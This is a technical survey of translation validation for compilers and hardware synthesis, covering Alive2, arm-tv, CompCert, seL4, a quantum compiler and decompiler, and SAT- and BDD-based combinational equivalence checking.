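Undef often caused errors. In *Alive2 Part 2*, Lopes and Regehr counted 95 failing unit tests at one point, 25 of which failed only because undef exists. They displayed both numbers on a public dashboard to encourage LLVM's developers to remove undef. LLVM has since deprecated it, according to Liao and colleagues.

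### From IR to machine code

Alive2 only checks IR, but LLVM's backends contain about a million more lines of C++ and perform many further optimizations. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles et al., 2025) describes arm-tv, a tool that checks the translation from IR to AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. After LLVM compiles a function, arm-tv translates the resulting machine instructions back into IR. LLVM's optimizer simplifies this IR, and Alive2 checks whether the result refines the original function.

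The translated function starts by reserving memory for the processor's registers, its four condition flags and a 4 KB stack. Each ARM instruction becomes a piece of IR that reads and writes this memory. arm-tv gives arbitrary initial contents to registers that the function may not rely on. If they started at zero, arm-tv could miss a bug in a function that works only when one of them happens to be zero.

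The translation must also preserve the exact meaning of each instruction. ARM's division returns 0 when the divisor is 0, while LLVM's is undefined. If arm-tv used LLVM's division alone, it could raise a false alarm on correct machine code that relies on the 0. arm-tv therefore adds explicit tests, and a single ARM instruction becomes nine IR instructions.

Berger and colleagues produced these translations in two ways. They wrote about 1,400 by hand from ARM's manual, and testing revealed many bugs. They also generated translations from ARM's machine-readable specification. These were almost entirely correct from the start and covered more of the instruction set. On functions from the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmarks, the share of checks that timed out was only 2 percentage points higher with the generated translations. So a checker's developers can take a language's meaning from its official machine-readable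 specification, if one exists, without losing much speed.

Separately compiled functions can work together only if they follow shared rules for calls. arm-tv checks that a function restores the registers its caller expects to find unchanged and keeps the stack pointer at a multiple of 16. After each call, arm-tv scrambles the registers that the called function may overwrite, so code that wrongly relies on their old values fails the check. It also checks that small integers fill their registers as the rules require. Since machine code treats a pointer as a plain number, the team gave Alive2 a second memory model, without provenance, for the ARM code.

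The team reported 46 previously unknown miscompilations (an earlier abstract said 40), and LLVM's developers have fixed 41. One bug involved code that replaces a single byte in a 16-byte vector. If the position was greater than 15, the IR result was poison, but the machine code wrote the byte outside the vector. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. The corrected code uses only the lowest four bits of the position, so the write stays inside the vector, although the result is still meaningless for positions above 15.

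In another case, arm-tv itself turned out to follow the wrong rule. LLVM allows a one-bit argument to be marked "sign-extend", meaning that copies of the bit fill the rest of the register. ARM's calling rules require such an argument to be padded with zeros to eight bits. One of the backend's two modes followed LLVM's rule, while the other mode and arm-tv applied ARM's rule first. The developers chose LLVM's rule, so the second mode and arm-tv had to change.

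Berger and colleagues worry most about errors that arm-tv misses because nobody thought to check the relevant rule. They don't have a list of the calling rules that they are certain is complete. Using LLVM's optimizer inside the checker also adds a lot of code to the trusted base. This use of the optimizer has caused a few false reports, and in principle an optimizer bug could hide a backend error.

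### Why Alive2 mainly finds bugs

In theory, a compiler could run Alive2 after every pass in every build and keep the earlier version of a function whenever Alive2 failed to prove the pass correct. But at the 2021 success rate, this would discard more than three quarters of the changes in the five programs. Checking SQLite also took more than six hours on an eight-core machine. Backend checks have similar problems. With a ten-minute limit per function, arm-tv timed out on 3.1 percent of LLVM's unit tests but on 40 percent of the functions from SPEC CPU 2017. Berger and colleagues wanted to give makers of safety-critical systems a tool for checking LLVM upgrades, but they say this goal is "not yet fully realized".

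Arithmetic causes some of the difficulty. For unsigned integers, (x/y)*y can never exceed x, but when Liao and colleagues asked Alive2 to prove this for 32-bit integers, it had not finished after two hours. The solver translates division and multiplication into large Boolean circuits, which make the simple algebraic reason hard to find. The researchers also tested Alive2 on 30 correct transformations, half of them chosen for their difficulty, and it proved 20. Language models that write proofs for the checker Lean have since proved the other ten.

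Alive2 also checks each function separately. If every function refines its original, so does the whole program. However, Alive2 cannot check some optimizations that work across functions, such as *inlining*, which copies one function's body into another.

Speeding up the checks can add to what engineers must trust. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes an extension in which LLVM tags the instructions that a pass changes, so that Alive2 checks only the changed fragment. The result is then reliable only if the tags are correct.

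These limits matter less when the aim is to find bugs. An inconclusive check uses some computer time, and a missed error leaves LLVM no worse than before, while a counterexample gives developers something they can reproduce. Most of arm-tv's discoveries came from combining it with *fuzzers*, programs that generate test cases at random. Fan and Regehr built one of these fuzzers, alive-mutate, to make random changes to tests written by people, as they describe in *High-Throughput, Formal-Methods-Assisted Fuzzing for LLVM*. Developers also use Alive2 to check a new optimization before adding it. Berger and colleagues report that by October 2025, more than 1,300 changes to LLVM mentioned Alive2, and it had found hundreds of bugs.

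Many errors remain in the parts of LLVM that Alive2 does not cover. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had AI agents read the code of LLVM's backends for AMD graphics chips and x86 processors. In one afternoon, for more than $10,000, they reported hundreds of plausible bugs. Lebar had examined only about 30 of them and found that the agents are sometimes wrong. But one was a serious error in which LLVM split an atomic store, a write that other threads must see all at once, into two ordinary ones. Neither Alive2's memory model nor arm-tv covers interactions between threads, so they cannot check for this kind of error.

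## CompCert and seL4: removing the compiler from what must be trusted

Alive2 helps LLVM's developers find bugs, but it isn't strictly sound, so people who run the compiled program still have to trust LLVM. Two other projects tried to remove the need to trust the compiler. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved some passes correct and used verified checkers to check the results of others. For seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof about its C source, researchers checked the machine code GCC produced instead of proving GCC correct.

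### Proved passes and checked passes

CompCert is written mostly in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant for writing programs and proofs. A small part of Coq, the kernel, checks every proof. The compiler works in passes that communicate through intermediate languages, each with a formal semantics, so Leroy could prove each pass correct separately. If each pass's output refines its input, the final output refines the original program.

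For each pass, the developers can either prove the pass correct or check its output each time it runs. By Leroy's theorem, an unproved pass followed by a verified checker counts as a verified pass if it reports an error whenever the checker rejects its result. The proof of the whole compiler needs only the guarantee for each pass, so it works with either kind.

The proofs of individual passes follow the source step by step and show that the compiled code can do the same. This is usually easier than proving refinement directly, which means showing that every behavior of the compiled code is a behavior of the source. The easier proof is enough because CompCert's assembly code is deterministic, so it has only one behavior for given inputs. If it were nondeterministic, it might also be able to do something the source cannot.

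Leroy found checks most useful for advanced optimizations and proved the simpler passes directly. In 2009, CompCert used checks only for auxiliary choices, such as which variables could share a register.

### Register allocation, checked backward

Before register allocation, a function can use any number of variables. A processor has only a few registers, so the allocator assigns each variable to a register or to a slot in stack memory. It may also insert instructions that move values between these locations. A typical mistake is to overwrite a register whose value the program still needs.

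CompCert's first register allocator used a naive method, proved correct, for variables that did not fit in registers. It saved them to memory after every assignment and reloaded them before every use. This worked well enough on PowerPC, which has many registers, but not on x86, which has few. In *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, Rideau and Leroy (2010) thought a better method would be too daunting to prove correct, so they wrote a verified checker instead.

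The allocator outputs the new function and a map from its instructions to the original ones. The map omits the moves that the allocator inserted. The checker first confirms that matched instructions perform the same operation and lead to matching instructions, with only inserted moves in between.

It then determines which values must agree. An equation such as b = R1 means variable b in the original function has the same value as register R1 in the new one. The checker starts at the return instruction and works backward. Suppose it reaches a matched pair of instructions that assign to variable x and register R. If a later instruction needs x in a different place, or needs R to hold a different variable, the checker rejects the function. Otherwise it removes the equation x = R, which the two instructions establish, and adds equations for their operands.

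Take a function with parameters a and b, which arrive in R0 and R1, and a result that must be returned in R0:

| Original | After allocation | Equations needed before this instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. t = a + b | R2 = R0 + R1 | a = R0, b = R1 |
| 2. u = t * a | R0 = R2 * R0 | t = R2, a = R0, b = R1 |
| 3. v = u - b | R0 = R0 - R1 | u = R0, b = R1 |
| 4. return v | return | v = R0 |

The last column reads from the bottom up. The return needs v = R0. Instruction 3 establishes this if u = R0 and b = R1 hold before it. Instruction 2 establishes u = R0, needs t = R2 and a = R0, and leaves b = R1 unchanged. Instruction 1 establishes t = R2 and needs a = R0 and b = R1. The parameters a and b arrive in R0 and R1, so the checker accepts.

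Suppose the allocator puts t in R1 instead of R2. Instruction 1 becomes R1 = R0 + R1, which overwrites b. Working backward, the checker reaches this instruction with b = R1 still in its list of equations, so it rejects the function. For a = 2 and b = 3, the original returns 7 and the faulty version returns 5.

The allocator could still use R1 for t if it saved b in a stack slot before instruction 1 and reloaded b into R1 before instruction 3. When the checker reaches the reload, it replaces b = R1 with b = slot. Instruction 1 does not change the slot, so there is no conflict. When the checker reaches the save, it changes b = slot back to b = R1 and accepts the allocation.

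At a branch, the checker combines the equations from both paths, and in a loop it repeats the analysis until the set of equations stops changing. At a function call, it rejects any equation that relies on a register the called function may overwrite. It also handles registers that share storage, such as those on x86, where writing to the 16-bit AX changes part of the 32-bit EAX.

One difficulty came from correct C programs such as this one:

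```
int share(int n) {
  int part;
  if (n > 0) part = 60 / n;
  if (n > 0) return part;
  return 0;
}
```

The function never uses "part" before setting it, but the checker does not detect that the two tests always agree. It therefore finds an equation for "part" at the start of the function, where the variable has no value. Rideau and Leroy ignore such equations for variables that are not parameters. This is safe because a program that did use an uninitialized variable would have undefined behavior, which the compiler does not have to preserve.

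The checker only confirms that both versions of the code apply the same operation to the same values, so it needs no rules of arithmetic and no solver. On CompCert's test programs, it raised no false alarms and added 6 percent to the total compilation time. It also found several mistakes in a new allocation method that Rideau and Leroy were trying out. It would reject an allocator that recomputed a constant instead of saving it, though they expected a new kind of equation could cover this case.

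The checker has 350 lines of code and 900 lines of proof, while a complete proof of the original allocation passes took more than 10,000 lines. The larger proof also guarantees that allocation never fails. With a checker, a bug in the allocator or a false alarm can still stop compilation with an error.

### Reordering instructions

Compilers reorder instructions so that processors, which can work on several at once, stay busy. *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* (Tristan and Leroy, 2008) presents verified checkers for two such optimizations. *List scheduling* reorders instructions within a block, a stretch of code without branches. *Trace scheduling* also moves instructions across branches and, where necessary, adds copies of the moved instructions on other paths.

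The checker for list scheduling executes both versions of a block symbolically, writing each final value as an expression in the initial ones. For the instructions z = x + y and t = z * y, the final value of t is (x₀ + y₀) * y₀, where x₀ and y₀ are the initial values. Necula's validator compared such expressions using rules of algebra, but this checker only has to test whether they are identical, because scheduling reorders operations without changing them.

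Besides comparing final values, the checker must make sure that the new block doesn't introduce errors. The blocks "x = 1" and "x = x / 0; x = 1" both end by setting x to 1, but the second crashes at the division. The checker records every operation in each block and accepts the new block only if the original also performs every operation in it. This ensures that if the original runs without an error, the new block does too.

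For trace scheduling, the checker represents the code as trees of possible paths and compares the original and scheduled versions at the end of each path. Converting a list of instructions into these trees is complicated, so Tristan and Leroy left the conversion unproved and wrote another verified checker for its result.

The two checkers took one person-year to design, program and prove. They have about 3,500 lines of algorithms and definitions and 7,300 lines of proof. On most test programs, checking took about as long as scheduling. The exception was an implementation of AES encryption, where list scheduling took 56 milliseconds and checking took 550. Expressions can grow very quickly. After the instructions r1 = r0 + r0, r2 = r1 + r1 and so on up to r30, the expression for r30 contains more than a billion copies of r0. Storing each repeated part only once would avoid this, but Tristan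 and Leroy had no Coq library for doing so.

The checkers caught all the errors the researchers planted in the schedulers and one they had made by accident. The tests covered only about a dozen small programs. The proof also covers only programs that finish, not those meant to run forever, such as control loops.

Tristan and Leroy also explain why a checker needs a proof more than most programs do. It is easy to find correct code that the checker should accept but hard to assemble a good collection of wrong code that it should reject, so tests may miss the errors that matter most.

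### What random testing found in CompCert

Random testing by Yang and colleagues gave some independent evidence about CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, generates programs that avoid undefined behavior, so correct compilers should agree on the results. They tested 11 compilers, and over four and a quarter years Csmith found more than 450 bugs in GCC and LLVM alone.

Yang and colleagues found five defects in CompCert, all in its unverified front end, which reads the C source and prepares it for the proved passes (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, 2013). Every other compiler they tested also had bugs in its middle end, the part that optimizes the program, but CompCert had none there (Yang and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, 2019). CompCert optimizes less than GCC or LLVM, which may explain part of the difference.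 But the location of its errors is consistent with the proof, which did not cover the front end.

Later tests made the compiler stop with an internal error, a different kind of failure and one that the correctness proof permits. According to a reply to Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, this happened after CompCert gained support for the "long long" integer type, which needed pairs of 32-bit registers. Csmith found several cases that the developers had forgotten.

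### What CompCert's guarantee rests on

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined what could still go wrong. The formal descriptions of C and the assembly language must be right, and so must Coq's kernel, in which developers have found about one critical bug a year. Coq translates the compiler into the programming language OCaml, so the translator and the OCaml compiler must also be trusted. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in the translator that would make CompCert produce wrong code, but CompCert may be the only major project that uses the translator, so it has had little testing.

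The unproved passes create a subtler risk. CompCert now calls its register allocator as an untrusted OCaml function. Coq assumes that a function always gives the same result for the same arguments, but an OCaml function can keep a counter and return a different number on each call. In an example from Monniaux and Boulmé, Coq proves that two calls of such a function give equal results, but the results differ when the program runs. A proof about the compiler could in principle rely on such an equality. Monniaux and Boulmé checked that some of the untrusted functions are simple enough to rule this out, but the register allocator uses a few variables that keep their values between calls.

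Monniaux and Boulmé think CompCert's developers are very unlikely to exploit a bug in Coq by accident, and assume that nobody would do so on purpose. As with Alive2's approximations, that assumption would be less safe if an AI agent wrote the proofs.

### Checking the compiled seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. Researchers had proved in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, that about 9,500 lines of its C code meet an abstract specification. This proof had more than 200,000 lines but covered only the source. Sewell and colleagues extended it to the machine code for ARM processors.

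The seL4 researchers had compiled the kernel with CompCert but were not satisfied with the result. CompCert's proof and the kernel's proof each contain a formal description of C, and the two descriptions might not match, especially where the kernel's developers deliberately broke the rules of the C standard. Comparing them would have been difficult because CompCert's proof is written in Coq and the kernel's in Isabelle/HOL, which use different logics.

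They therefore used the same formal model of the C source as the kernel proof for their reference. This also meant that the program that translates C into the model no longer had to be trusted. If that program mistranslated a line, the kernel proof would apply to the mistranslated version, and the machine code would fail the check unless GCC had made the same mistake.

The machine code needed a formal model too. A decompiler built by Myreen turns each compiled function into a mathematical one and proves that the instructions compute it. The proof relies on a detailed model of ARM processors that researchers at Cambridge had tested against real hardware. For example, GCC compiles a function that averages two unsigned integers into an addition, a shift and a return. The decompiler produces:

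avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1,

where ">>> 1" shifts the number right by one bit, which halves it. The decompiler also has to separate the stack from the rest of memory, because the C model does not store local variables in memory at all. This is possible because seL4's code never takes the address of a local variable.

Sewell and colleagues then translated both versions into a simple common language of assignments, conditions and calls, and compared them function by function. They used SMT solvers to prove that equal inputs led to equal outputs and memory. When both versions called the same function with the same arguments, they could assume the same result, because that function was checked separately. They could also assume that the source never divided by zero or used a null pointer, because the kernel proof had already ruled this out.

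For a loop with a small fixed number of iterations, the tool used a solver to confirm the limit and then examined each iteration separately. For other loops, it searched for a point in the C loop and a point in the compiled loop that the two programs reach in step, along with equations between their variables. It then proved by induction that the equations hold every time the programs reach those points. This is the same kind of simulation relation as in the earlier example with j = 4*i. For 33 of the 43 loops, the induction succeeded with the first plausible candidate. The other ten needed an average of 15 attempts.

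The results depended on GCC's optimization level, which was 1 or 2:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 (90%) | 145 (64%) |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Check abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 min | 4 h 23 min |

At level 1, the check succeeded for every function that the kernel proof covered. Most of the 26 exceptions were functions that control the hardware directly, which the kernel proof had also left out. At level 2, GCC copied these hardware operations into many other functions, which accounts for 47 of the 62 abandoned checks. Most of the failed proofs involved loops that GCC had restructured. Level 2 was seL4's normal setting, and switching to level 1 made system calls 15 to 20 percent slower.

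Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, and the seL4 team had already worked around the ones it knew of. They had to adjust the kernel's source in a few places. For example, their model could not handle unused gaps between the fields of a data structure, so they changed some data types to keep GCC from leaving such gaps.

GCC was no longer part of the trusted base, but several other things were:

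- the model of the ARM processor;
- the kernel's assembly routines and its direct accesses to hardware;
- the loading of the program into memory;
- the unproved translation of the decompiled functions into the common language;
- the SMT solvers and the tool that used them.

The tool was unverified, unlike CompCert's checker. A follow-up paper, *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised C*, formalized the tool's proof rules in Isabelle/HOL so that the proof assistant could eventually repeat the check.

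### A quantum compiler and a decompiler

Two systems from 2026 use verified checkers for new kinds of output. The first, qlin, compiles programs for quantum computers that measure some quantum bits during a run and use the results to choose later operations. Each choice takes time, and *Latency-Preserving Rewrites and Translation Validation for Dynamic Quantum Circuits* (Malarchick, 2026) describes how qlin reduces the delay, for example by replacing three if-statements about the same two measured bits with a single choice among several cases.

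The passes that make these changes are unproved Rust code. A checker with a soundness proof in Lean compares each result with its source program. When a pass replaces if-statements, the proof requires that the original conditions read only the measured bits that the new choice uses, that the operations they control do not change those bits, and that each case performs exactly the operations the original would have selected. The checker accepted all 976 compiled programs in the benchmarks, so it raised no false alarms there, but it also caught no compiler errors.

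A compiled program can compute the right result and still run slower than its source. In one of Malarchick's examples, moving a measurement earlier in the program leaves the result unchanged but raises the expected running time from 1,532 to 1,690 nanoseconds, because another operation must then wait for it. A check of the results alone would accept this move, but qlin's rules forbid it. For 66 of the outputs, a separate check confirmed that the compiler had not delayed the program. These times come from a model of the hardware, and tests on an IBM quantum computer were too noisy to show whether the model ranks programs correctly.

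*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, a decompiler that reconstructs C code from assembly code that CompCert produced. This is useful when the source is no longer available. The decompiler has nine stages, each of which undoes one step of CompCert. Unproved programs generate candidates, and only verified code can accept them.

For some stages, the decompiler checks its guess at the higher-level program by running the corresponding CompCert pass on it. If the result is exactly the given lower-level program, CompCert's existing proof shows that the guess has the right behavior. Requiring an exact match would be too strict for register allocation, where many different choices are correct, so that stage uses a verified checker for allocations.

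When Priya and colleagues supplied the exact types of each function's arguments and results, the decompiler succeeded on all 3,173 test inputs. Assembly code does not contain these types, so in practice the decompiler has to guess them. With only its own guesses, it succeeded on 59 percent of 3,164 inputs. Suggestions from other tools, improved reconstruction and longer searches raised this to 82 percent. When a search fails, the decompiler produces no C code.

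The checkers compare the C code with the assembly code plus the types the decompiler guessed, so part of the reference comes from an unproved search. The decompiler's first guess matched the types that CompCert had used in only 41 percent of cases, so an accepted program may declare its functions differently from the lost source. The program that reads the assembly text must also be trusted, because if it misreads an instruction, the checkers will compare the C code with the wrong program.

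## Synthesized logic: combinational equivalence checking

The seL4 result relies on a model of the ARM processor, and a processor is the output of a synthesis tool. Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) point out in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* that such tools often stay in the trusted base even when researchers have proved a processor design correct. For example, the proof for the Silver processor assumes that the tools that turn its RTL into a chip configuration have no bugs.

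Chip engineers usually check each netlist against its RTL instead of proving the synthesis tool correct. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Case For FPGA Equivalence Checking*, this check has almost entirely replaced netlist simulation for custom chips. The check is newer for FPGAs, chips whose logic can be configured after manufacture.

### From a block of RTL to a SAT question

Take a small block with one register, "busy", and one output, "alarm":

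```
at each clock tick:  busy  = (a AND b) OR (a AND c)
at all times:        alarm = busy AND d
```

The synthesis tool simplifies (a AND b) OR (a AND c) to a AND (b OR c), which needs two gates rather than three. The checker has to confirm that the block still behaves the same.

Because busy stores a value, the alarm depends on earlier inputs, so a direct comparison would have to track the block over multiple clock cycles. The checker avoids this by matching the register in the RTL with the one in the netlist, usually by name, and cutting both circuits there. It treats the stored value as an extra input and the next value to be stored as an extra output. Each circuit is then two pieces of *combinational* logic, which has no memory. One computes the next value of busy from a, b and c, and the other computes alarm from busy and d.

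If both pieces agree with their counterparts and the matched registers start with the same values, the two circuits agree at every clock tick, by induction. The matched registers are a simulation relation, which is easy to find because, as in CVT, the tool normally keeps the names. Circuits whose registers no longer match need sequential equivalence checking instead.

To compare two pieces of logic, the checker joins them into one circuit called a *miter*. Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, describe the usual construction. Inputs with the same name are connected, and each pair of outputs goes into an XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results. The two pieces are equivalent if the miter's output can never be 1. For the next value of busy, the miter is:

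((a AND b) OR (a AND c)) XOR (a AND (b OR c))

A SAT solver takes this as a list of *clauses*, each made of conditions joined by "or". An AND gate with inputs a and b and output p becomes three clauses: "not p or a", "not p or b", and "not a or not b or p". One more clause requires the miter's output to be 1. The solver finds no solution here, because both versions give 0 when a is 0 and reduce to b OR c when a is 1.

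Now suppose a faulty tool builds a AND (b XOR c). This differs from the original only when a, b and c are all 1. The original then gives 1 and the faulty version gives 0, so the solver returns a = b = c = 1 as a counterexample.

### Why the checker cannot list every case

With three inputs, anyone can check all eight cases:

```
a b c                    000 001 010 011 100 101 110 111
(a AND b) OR (a AND c)    0   0   0   0   0   1   1   1
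a AND (b OR c)            0   0   0   0   0   1   1   1
a AND (b XOR c)           0   0   0   0   0   1   1   0
```

An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 128 input bits and therefore 2^128 input patterns, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion patterns per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Testing a random sample is fast but would probably miss a fault that affects only a few patterns.

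Combinational equivalence checking is *co-NP-complete*. If two circuits differ, a counterexample is a short proof of the difference. No known method quickly proves equivalence for every pair of equivalent circuits, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Practical checkers rely on features common in real circuits.

### Decision diagrams

The first widely used engines relied on *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs). A BDD represents a logic function as a series of tests on its inputs, always in the same order. For a AND (b OR c), it tests a first. If a is 0, the result is 0. Otherwise it tests b, and if b is 0, it tests c. The program that builds the diagram merges identical parts and removes tests that don't affect the result.

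This makes the diagram *canonical*, meaning that for a given order of inputs, every circuit for the same function produces the same diagram. The two correct versions of the example both produce the diagram above, which has three tests. The faulty version needs four, because the effect of c depends on b. Once the diagrams exist, comparing them is trivial.

Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) can be hard to build. An adder's BDD stays small if the two numbers' bits are ordered in pairs, but a multiplier's grows exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order. SAT solvers gradually replaced BDDs because BDDs for large designs needed too much memory.

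Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues (2002), in *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification*, combined the two methods. Their program first removed duplicate gates as it built the circuit. This helped even with a single design, since 30 to 50 percent of the gates in industrial netlists generated from RTL were redundant. The program then used small BDDs to find and merge equal signals inside the miter, which left less for a SAT procedure to search. It alternated between BDDs and SAT, raising the limits on both until one of them reached an answer.

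### SAT sweeping

Most checkers now use a SAT solver for the internal comparisons too, a method called *SAT sweeping*. Take two 64-bit adders that compute their carries differently. At each position, x and y are the two bits to be added and k is the carry from the position before. The next carry is:

- in one adder, (x AND y) OR (k AND (x OR y));
- in the other, (x AND y) OR (k AND (x XOR y)).

These agree, because OR and XOR differ only when x and y are both 1, and then x AND y already makes the carry 1. A sweep proceeds as follows:

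1. It simulates both adders on random inputs and groups the signals that always had equal values.
2. Starting near the inputs, it asks the solver whether two signals in a group can ever differ.
3. If they cannot, it merges them, so that both adders use the same signal from there on.
4. If they can, it simulates the solver's counterexample on the whole miter, which may also split other groups.

After the sweep merges the first carries, the second carry in each adder depends on the same three signals: two input bits and the merged carry. The same is true at every later position. Each comparison has eight cases, so checking 64 positions takes 512 cases instead of 2^128.

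Reusing counterexamples matters because most guesses are wrong. In tests by Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (*Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, 2024), more than 90 percent of solver calls during sweeping ended in a counterexample. Mishchenko and colleagues got more from each counterexample by also simulating the patterns produced by flipping its bits one at a time. Where calls that ended in a counterexample took up most of the runtime, this roughly halved their number.

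Sweeping works because synthesis tools mostly rewrite a few gates at a time, so many signals in the netlist still have an equivalent in the original circuit. If two circuits had no equivalent signals between their inputs and outputs, the solver would still have to handle the whole problem at once.

### Why multipliers resist

A multiplier forms many partial products and adds them. Different designs add them in different orders, so their intermediate sums differ and the sweep finds little to merge. The additions also produce long chains of XOR gates, for which a SAT solver's proof may need exponentially many clauses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, report that modern SAT solvers could not prove the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers equal in 12 hours, while simulating all 2^32 input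 patterns (about 4.3 billion) proved it in four minutes.

Their checker, HybridCEC, therefore uses either a SAT solver or exhaustive simulation for each pair of signals. It uses simulation when the logic behind the pair has many XOR chains relative to its number of inputs. In one industrial circuit, the solver failed to prove ten pairs within an hour each, while simulation took at most 132 seconds per pair. Another 16 pairs had too many inputs for simulation, and the solver proved each in under 0.01 seconds.

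Chen and colleagues tested several methods on 50 pairs of industrial arithmetic circuits, with a limit of one hour per pair:

| Method | Pairs proved equivalent |
|---|---|
| HybridCEC | 45 |
| HybridCEC with only the SAT solver | 27 |
| HybridCEC with only exhaustive simulation | 18 |
| SAT sweeping in ABC | 25 |
| One SAT query for the whole miter | 26 |
| One BDD for the whole miter | 23 |

ABC is a widely used open-source program for synthesis and verification, and AI agents have since rewritten it. HybridCEC recognizes repeated parts, such as many copies of the same small adder, and does not prove them again. Without this feature, it solved 39 of the 50 circuit pairs. All the pairs were equivalent, so the experiment measured how often the checkers could finish, not whether they caught faults.

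*ReVEAL* (2025) uses a neural network to help identify the construction of an optimized multiplier, then picks a multiplier of the same construction from a library of verified ones. The two have many equal signals, so a SAT-based check can compare them. A wrong guess may leave the check unfinished but cannot make it accept a faulty multiplier, since every multiplier in the library has already been verified.

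### Exhaustive simulation on a graphics chip

Liu and Young's *Simulation-based Parallel Sweeping* replaces the SAT solver inside the sweep with exhaustive simulation on a graphics processor (GPU), which can work on many patterns at once. If a pair of signals depends on too many inputs, the program looks for a small set of intermediate signals that determines both, then tries every combination of values for that set instead.

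This shortcut can prove two signals equal but cannot prove them different. Suppose one intermediate signal is x OR y and another is y AND z. The first can never be 0 while the second is 1, because the second is 1 only when y is 1, which makes the first 1 too. If the two signals being compared differ only for that impossible combination, they are still equivalent. The program therefore treats any difference it finds this way as inconclusive and tries other intermediate signals. It passes any comparisons that remain unresolved to ABC.

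The tests used nine public circuits, each enlarged by repeated doubling. The program compared each one with a version that ABC had optimized. Alone, it proved four of the nine. Together with ABC, it was on average 4.89 times as fast as ABC alone and 4.88 times as fast as Conformal, a commercial checker from Cadence. The averages hide large differences:

| Circuit | ABC alone | Conformal | GPU, then ABC | Share of miter removed by GPU |
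|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | unfinished after 122 days | 33 hours | 33 hours | 100% |
| Multiplier | 40 minutes | 54 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 100% |
| Square root | 5.7 hours | 8.5 hours | 5.7 hours | 0.7% |
| Voter | 17 hours | 19 minutes | 9.9 hours | 43.5% |

ABC ran on a single processor thread and Conformal on up to 16, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware. The doubled circuits also suit a GPU because they consist of many copies that it can process in parallel.

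The multiplier was easy to check here, although the SAT solvers failed on multipliers in Chen and colleagues' example. ABC had only rewritten it locally, so its two versions had the same construction. The miter had more than 52 million nodes, while the five pairs that HybridCEC failed to prove had at most 25,000 gates each. Similarity between the two versions can therefore matter much more than size.

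Other work tries to preserve more of the structure. *FORWORD* (2025) merges whole numbers instead of single bits, which avoids breaking a multiplication into gates when both versions contain the same one. In AES encryption problems, it could merge about half of the nodes, and equivalence was then trivial to prove.

*RTLREX* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs RTL from a netlist and checks the result against that netlist. If the direct check is inconclusive, an AI agent suggests internal signals that should be equal and divides the problem into smaller proofs. The system must prove each equality before a later proof can use it, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot cause a false acceptance.

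### What guards the checker

Herklotz and Wickerson simulated the counterexamples to confirm the faults they had found, and doing so also exposed a bug in their simulator. An answer of "equivalent" comes with no counterexample to simulate, so confirming it requires a certificate.

The standard kind is a DRAT log, a list of the clauses the solver added while deriving a contradiction. Unlike the certificate in Philipp's example, it does not cite the earlier lines that justify each step. For the step that established x in that example, the log would contain only "x". To check that step, a separate program assumes x is false and works out the consequences until they contradict an earlier clause. DRAT also permits some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, provided a simple test shows that adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The log also records which clauses the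 solver deleted, so that the checking program has fewer to search.

SAT sweeping makes such logs harder to use because it spreads the proof over many small queries. A log of the last query would not prove that the earlier merges were correct. Biere and colleagues avoid this by giving the whole miter to the SAT solver Kissat as one list of clauses. Kissat uses a second, smaller solver internally to find and merge equal signals, and it can log the whole argument as a single proof.

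The tests compared circuits from two hardware-verification competitions with versions optimized by ABC. With logging on, Kissat proved 335 of 341 pairs equivalent in one set and 309 of 324 in the other. A separate program, dpr-trim, confirmed 331 and 309 of these proofs. ABC's own sweeping, without such logs, proved 335 and 320, so requiring certificates lost few results on these circuits.

Logs also make it safer to use unfamiliar solvers. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes SAT solvers that software adapted to particular kinds of problems. One, adapted to circuit equivalence, solved three of four validation problems, while the baseline solved one. When its general search finds no solution, it writes a DRAT log for an external program to check.

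However, a log starts from the clauses, so it cannot show that they describe the right circuits. Users must still trust the program that reads the RTL and the netlist and builds the miter. Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues provide evidence in *Who checks the checkers?* that this part can fail. They tested three commercial checkers that compare RTL with a specification in SystemC, a hardware-modeling extension of C++. Their tool generated small programs without inputs, ran each one to get its result, and had the checker compare the program with a circuit that always outputs that result.

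When a checker wrongly reported a difference, it also displayed the incorrect value it had calculated for the program. The researchers built a circuit that outputs this value, and the checker accepted it. They found 16 bugs, nine of which caused false acceptances, and the vendors have confirmed seven of those. One checker accepted the integer 1 as equal to the floating-point number 1, although it was supposed to compare bits and the two have different bit patterns. Every bug involved a combination of language features.

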